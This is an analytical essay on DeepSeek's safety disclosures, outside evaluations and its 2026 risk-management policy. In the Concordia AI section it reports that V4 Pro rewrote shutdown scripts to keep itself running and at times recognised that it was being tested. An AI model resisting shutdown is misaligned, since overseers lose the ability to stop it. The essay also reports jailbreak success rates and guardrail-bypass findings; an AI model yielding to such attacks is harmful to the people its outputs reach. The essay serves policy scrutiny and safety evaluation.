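The complaint about missing documents is strongest where DeepSeek had promised more openness. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Commitments that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024, the month V3 was released. The companies promised to look for severe threats through red teaming, to be open about their models' capabilities and limitations, and to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the commitments as a hopeful sign and wanted Chinese companies to publish safety frameworks next. He did not review the V3 report, which has no red-teaming results and whose only listed limitations concern hardware and speed.

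Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized DeepSeek's safeguards as weak in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", he said, and did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested. He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but thought models might be within a year or so.

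Amodei gave no scores and didn't say which model version he meant, so outsiders can't check his account. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and in the same interview he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His admission that the model was not yet dangerous is more persuasive than his criticism, because it weakened his case.

In *DeepSeek v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the engineering in the technical report but worried about open release. He asked whether anyone could still contain dangerous capabilities if a company could train such a model for $5.5 million and publish it. He did not think the situation was hopeless. He called for cooperation between the United States and China, and opposed letting anyone "off the hook" on safety, transparency or liability. His post also quotes a user, Michael Tontchev, who found safety "relatively weak"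 in DeepSeek's online chat but was unsure which version he had used, so his comment is very limited evidence about the original V3.

Amodei disagreed about open release, calling the availability of weights mostly a "red herring" and arguing that a model's power matters far more. He held that a weak model is harmless whether or not its weights are public, and that a very powerful one should not reach an adversary through theft or publication. Testing before release is important under either position.

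Some American criticism was as much about DeepSeek being Chinese as about its safety practices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, raised concerns that a better system card would do very little to address. He told Axios that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push party narratives and spreading fast, "like Huawei on steroids".

### The defences

V3 may not have been capable enough to add serious risk. Amodei's admission and the Shanghai results both support this. Even V3-0324, an improved version of the original V3, stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks. It solved 20 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a test of multi-step work with tools, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 61 per cent.

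No study has tested whether people with harmful aims would get further with V3 than with a search engine. This gap matters most in biology and chemistry, where Shanghai AI Lab could not give a firm rating. V3's lag behind the frontier is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may get more from a weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses. There is also less reason for reassurance as DeepSeek's models improve. V4 Pro was roughly as capable as GPT-5, and Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts.

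A second defence is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. CAISI's work supports this, because the agency ran fixed copies of the models on hardware it controlled, without needing DeepSeek's cooperation. Other evidence did not depend on published weights, however. Shanghai AI Lab and Fangcun used hosted versions, and Cisco ran the same jailbreak test on closed models as on R1. Finding a weakness also does not fix the copies that people already have.

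Some readers of Cisco's post replied that businesses can add their own filters to an open model. That is reasonable for a company building a customer-service assistant, but those filters don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it. Open-weight models also differ in how well they resist attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

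DeepSeek may also have tested its models without publishing the results. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao, who summarised the story, could not give the evaluation's scope or timing, and DeepSeek did not comment. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* says the evaluation covered self-replication and cyberattacks, citing one person familiar with the matter.

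Sarah Sun, who directs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, explained why a Chinese company might keep such work private. She said American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies avoid publicity about risks because they will struggle to win over regulators and investors if a model looks risky.

The newspaper's story is some evidence that DeepSeek did more than it documented, but it isn't evidence that the company tested V3. The story appeared nine months after V3's release, and the accounts of it include no model names, dates or findings.

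### What outside tests can replace

Outside tests can supply much of what the V3 report lacks, and researchers could still run them on the original V3. But tests run after a release can't influence it. Shanghai AI Lab ended its evaluation period on 10 July 2025, more than three months after DeepSeek published V3-0324.

Outside tests also can't show what DeepSeek knew when it published the weights. DeepSeek may have found the weaknesses Cisco later measured and released the model anyway, or it may never have looked for them. Cisco's result would be the same either way, so only evidence from inside the company could settle the question.

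## What DeepSeek published later

DeepSeek made its first public safety promises in December 2024, the month it released V3. It signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing. Besides the promises on red teaming, openness and open-source projects that Singer described, the seventeen companies that signed agreed to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, and study the risks of advanced systems.

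The commitments resemble those made at the Seoul summit, which DeepSeek did not sign, but they require less. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The Chinese text doesn't set such a level or include a promise to stop. A company could do the red teaming it promised without publishing the results.

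### The disclosures of September 2025

In early September 2025, DeepSeek published a guide for users on how its models work and how it trains them. The company says it wants to protect users' "right to know and control" and reduce the risks of improper use. Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, reported that DeepSeek uses the guide to describe how it filters training data, a subject missing from the V3 report, and to warn of hallucination and abuse. DeepSeek says in the guide that its pre-training data come mainly from public online sources and authorised third parties. The guide covers DeepSeek's models in general, so it is only weak evidence of what the company filtered out for V3.

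The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published later that month, went much further. Its supplement has a safety report with results from six public benchmarks: Simple Safety Tests, BBQ (social bias), Anthropic's red-team prompts, XSTest (which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous), Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. DeepSeek tested its models alone and with the guardrails from its online service. These guardrails check each conversation against a list of risky keywords and send any that match to V3, which judges whether the conversation is unsafe.

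The guardrails made the largest difference on HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model. R1 scored 35.0 alone and 89.3 with guardrails. V3, which DeepSeek included for comparison, scored 67.0 and 96.0, while GPT-4o scored 72.7. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score largely to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which are much less worrying than requests for weapons. Across all six benchmarks, R1 averaged 85.9 without guardrails and 95.0 with them.

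DeepSeek also combined its own test questions with more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and unsafe answers became more common in every model it tested. The company concluded that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people often run them without guardrails, and it advised developers to add filters like its own. Cisco had reached a similar view of R1's weakness eight months earlier.

The supplement therefore supplied some of the refusal results missing from the V3 report, about nine months after the weights came out. DeepSeek did not test R1 for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system, helping a novice make a pathogen or evading human control. HarmBench includes some requests about chemical and biological weapons, but it measures only whether a model complies, and a compliant answer may be useless to an attacker.

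DeepSeek did not publish such supplements regularly. Its V3.2 technical report of December 2025 covers architecture, training and benchmarks but has no safety section. The first V4 Pro has the version number 0424, which suggests an April 2026 release. DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment in that summer's AI Safety Index, which suggests that V4's launch documents added little safety information.

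### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek's approach changed in November 2026 with Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned and paid for. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and could not veto them, and that the two agreed the payment in advance, regardless of the outcome.

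These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a result. DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, and an evaluator may hope for more work from the same client. Several published findings are unflattering to DeepSeek, which is some reassurance.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 for dangerous capabilities in five areas, which were cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

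The model's risks were not negligible, however. It can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help people without the usual knowledge with tasks such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It knew a great deal about chemistry but was not the strongest model tested. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than its predecessor did, but less often than the other models.

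The model did worse against jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their prompts to it, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who download the weights don't get these guardrails. Concordia AI also warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky in deployment.

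The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising the benchmark as a test. The model had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods.

Concordia AI tested only through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model. Its results, like Shanghai AI Lab's, therefore don't cover altered copies. If the version number 0813 means the model came out in August, these results also became public about three months after the release.

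### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. It was the company's first public safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute had been asking for one since the summer of 2025.

The file was gone by the next day. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), compared the page on the two dates and described the policy from copies social media users had saved. The press accounts give no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering it, so the policy's current status is uncertain.

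The fullest description comes from Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidx. DeepSeek says it will keep releasing open weights, and the policy concerns which models it will release this way and under what conditions. It covers four risk areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** a model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** a model could make it easier to design, obtain or use such weapons.
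- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or influence someone with power over important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** a model could depart from its intended goals and escape human control.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) draws this distinction from the policy.

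DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and API. A model that passes the assessment for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. Every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without the service's guardrails.

### Tiers and release conditions

The policy sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers in every risk area. With c for the candidate's capability in an area, o for that of the strongest open-weight model and f for the frontier level, set by leading models available only through controlled services, the rule is:

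L1: c < o
L2: o ≤ c < f
L3: c ≥ f

| Tier | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

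A single L3 rating triggers the strictest conditions for the weights. DeepSeek does not base the tier on average benchmark scores, because a model can trail the frontier overall and still lead in one dangerous skill.

A red line is a level of risk that a release must not cross. DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. According to Guancha, the analysis has five types of red line and defines risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities the model provides. The same skill in finding software flaws could therefore be acceptable in a monitored service but too risky in a model that anyone can download.

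DeepSeek then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and records how uncertain the estimate is and why. It also records how much risk the new model adds, both by itself and in combination with what is already available. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three possible responses: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability.

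An AI ethics committee of at least seven people supervises all this. It has a chair and two vice-chairs, and its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release. That should help, although the committee's members from management and product teams may have reasons to want a launch.

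The policy also describes earlier safeguards. DeepSeek says it checks the sources of its pre-training data, filters the text, and uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models safer. After a release, it monitors news and research about the model and accepts reports of problems. It promises to protect its systems against theft and unauthorised release of model weights, which matters more now that it may keep some weights private.

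According to Cheng, DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use cover the harms in the four risk areas. But it now releases most of its weights under the MIT License, and it would need different terms to restrict harmful uses by people who download a model.

The most useful change for outsiders may be in the model cards. DeepSeek promises to publish one with every general-purpose model, along with a technical report where appropriate. Together, these documents must describe the model's intended uses, its known limitations, its training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in that data. They must also confirm that the model went through the policy's assessment, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why DeepSeek released the model.

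### Weaknesses of the policy

DeepSeek assigns tiers by comparing a model with its rivals, so the boundaries move whenever another company releases a stronger model. This makes some sense, because a model weaker than one already available for download gives most attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But if a competitor published the weights of a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker one in L1 and release it without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's estimate of combined risk might reveal the danger, but the L1 conditions don't require the committee's approval.

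V4 Pro 0813 shows how lenient L1 could be. Concordia AI found the model weaker than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so it would seem to fall in L1 in all of them. Its safety scores dropped sharply under jailbreak attacks, but this would not change its tier, because the tiers are based on capability. DeepSeek would have to address that weakness in its ordinary safety assessment.

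The red lines are meant to supply the limits that the tiers lack. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. Numerical limits alone would not be enough, since benchmark scores do not reliably predict whether a real attack would succeed. But two careful experts could disagree about whether a margin is sufficient, and readers of a model card may see only the conclusion. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to rules such as the EU's AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

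Another concern is that Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, also carried out the assessment that DeepSeek paid for. Its expertise makes it an obvious choice for both, but an evaluator that hadn't helped write the framework would be better able to notice a risk that the framework misses.

DeepSeek's responses to unacceptable risk all concern the release of a model, and none commits the company to stopping training. Most of the frameworks METR studied have conditions for halting development. DeepSeek plans evaluations at important stages of training, so it might find a problem early, but under the reported rules it could continue training.

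No one outside the company has yet seen DeepSeek apply the policy by placing a new model in L2 or L3, refusing a release or explaining a decision in a model card.

### Early reactions

Many developers worried that DeepSeek was preparing to abandon open weights. Guancha thought they had misread the policy, because it opens by reaffirming open weights. Both views have some basis, since the policy keeps open release as the norm for most models, but people who run DeepSeek's models on their own machines may have to wait for the strongest ones or do without them. Guancha also noted that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced steps to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, so DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company reconsidering open release.

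Other commentators were unsure how the rules would work in practice. Cheng wanted to know whether DeepSeek would keep testing without guardrails, how it would measure a safety margin, and whether it could respond to signs of danger after a release. Liu questioned whether any company would keep a voluntary promise that conflicted with its commercial interests. If DeepSeek delayed the launch of a model it badly wanted to sell, that would be better evidence on this point than anything in the policy.

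### Applying the tiers to V3

If DeepSeek had followed this policy in December 2024, V3's general ability might have put it at L2 or L3. The V3 report claims that the model beat all other open models and rivalled leading closed ones such as GPT-4o. L2 may be the better guess, because OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, was already out.

But general ability does not determine the tier. To place V3 in a tier for cyberattacks, DeepSeek would have needed to run the same hacking tests on V3 and the strongest open models of the time, then compare V3 with closed models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would have needed similar comparisons for chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. The V3 report has no results in any of these areas. V3 could have led the open models in mathematics but trailed one of them in hacking, which would have put it in L1 for cyberattacks.

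DeepSeek's publications and Shanghai AI Lab's later cyberattack tests do not establish V3's tier. The HarmBench score in the R1 supplement measures refusals rather than capability. The Shanghai AI Lab results concern an updated model and do not show how the original V3 compared with its rivals in December 2024. Researchers could still estimate the tier by running the missing tests on V3 and on the other models available at the time.
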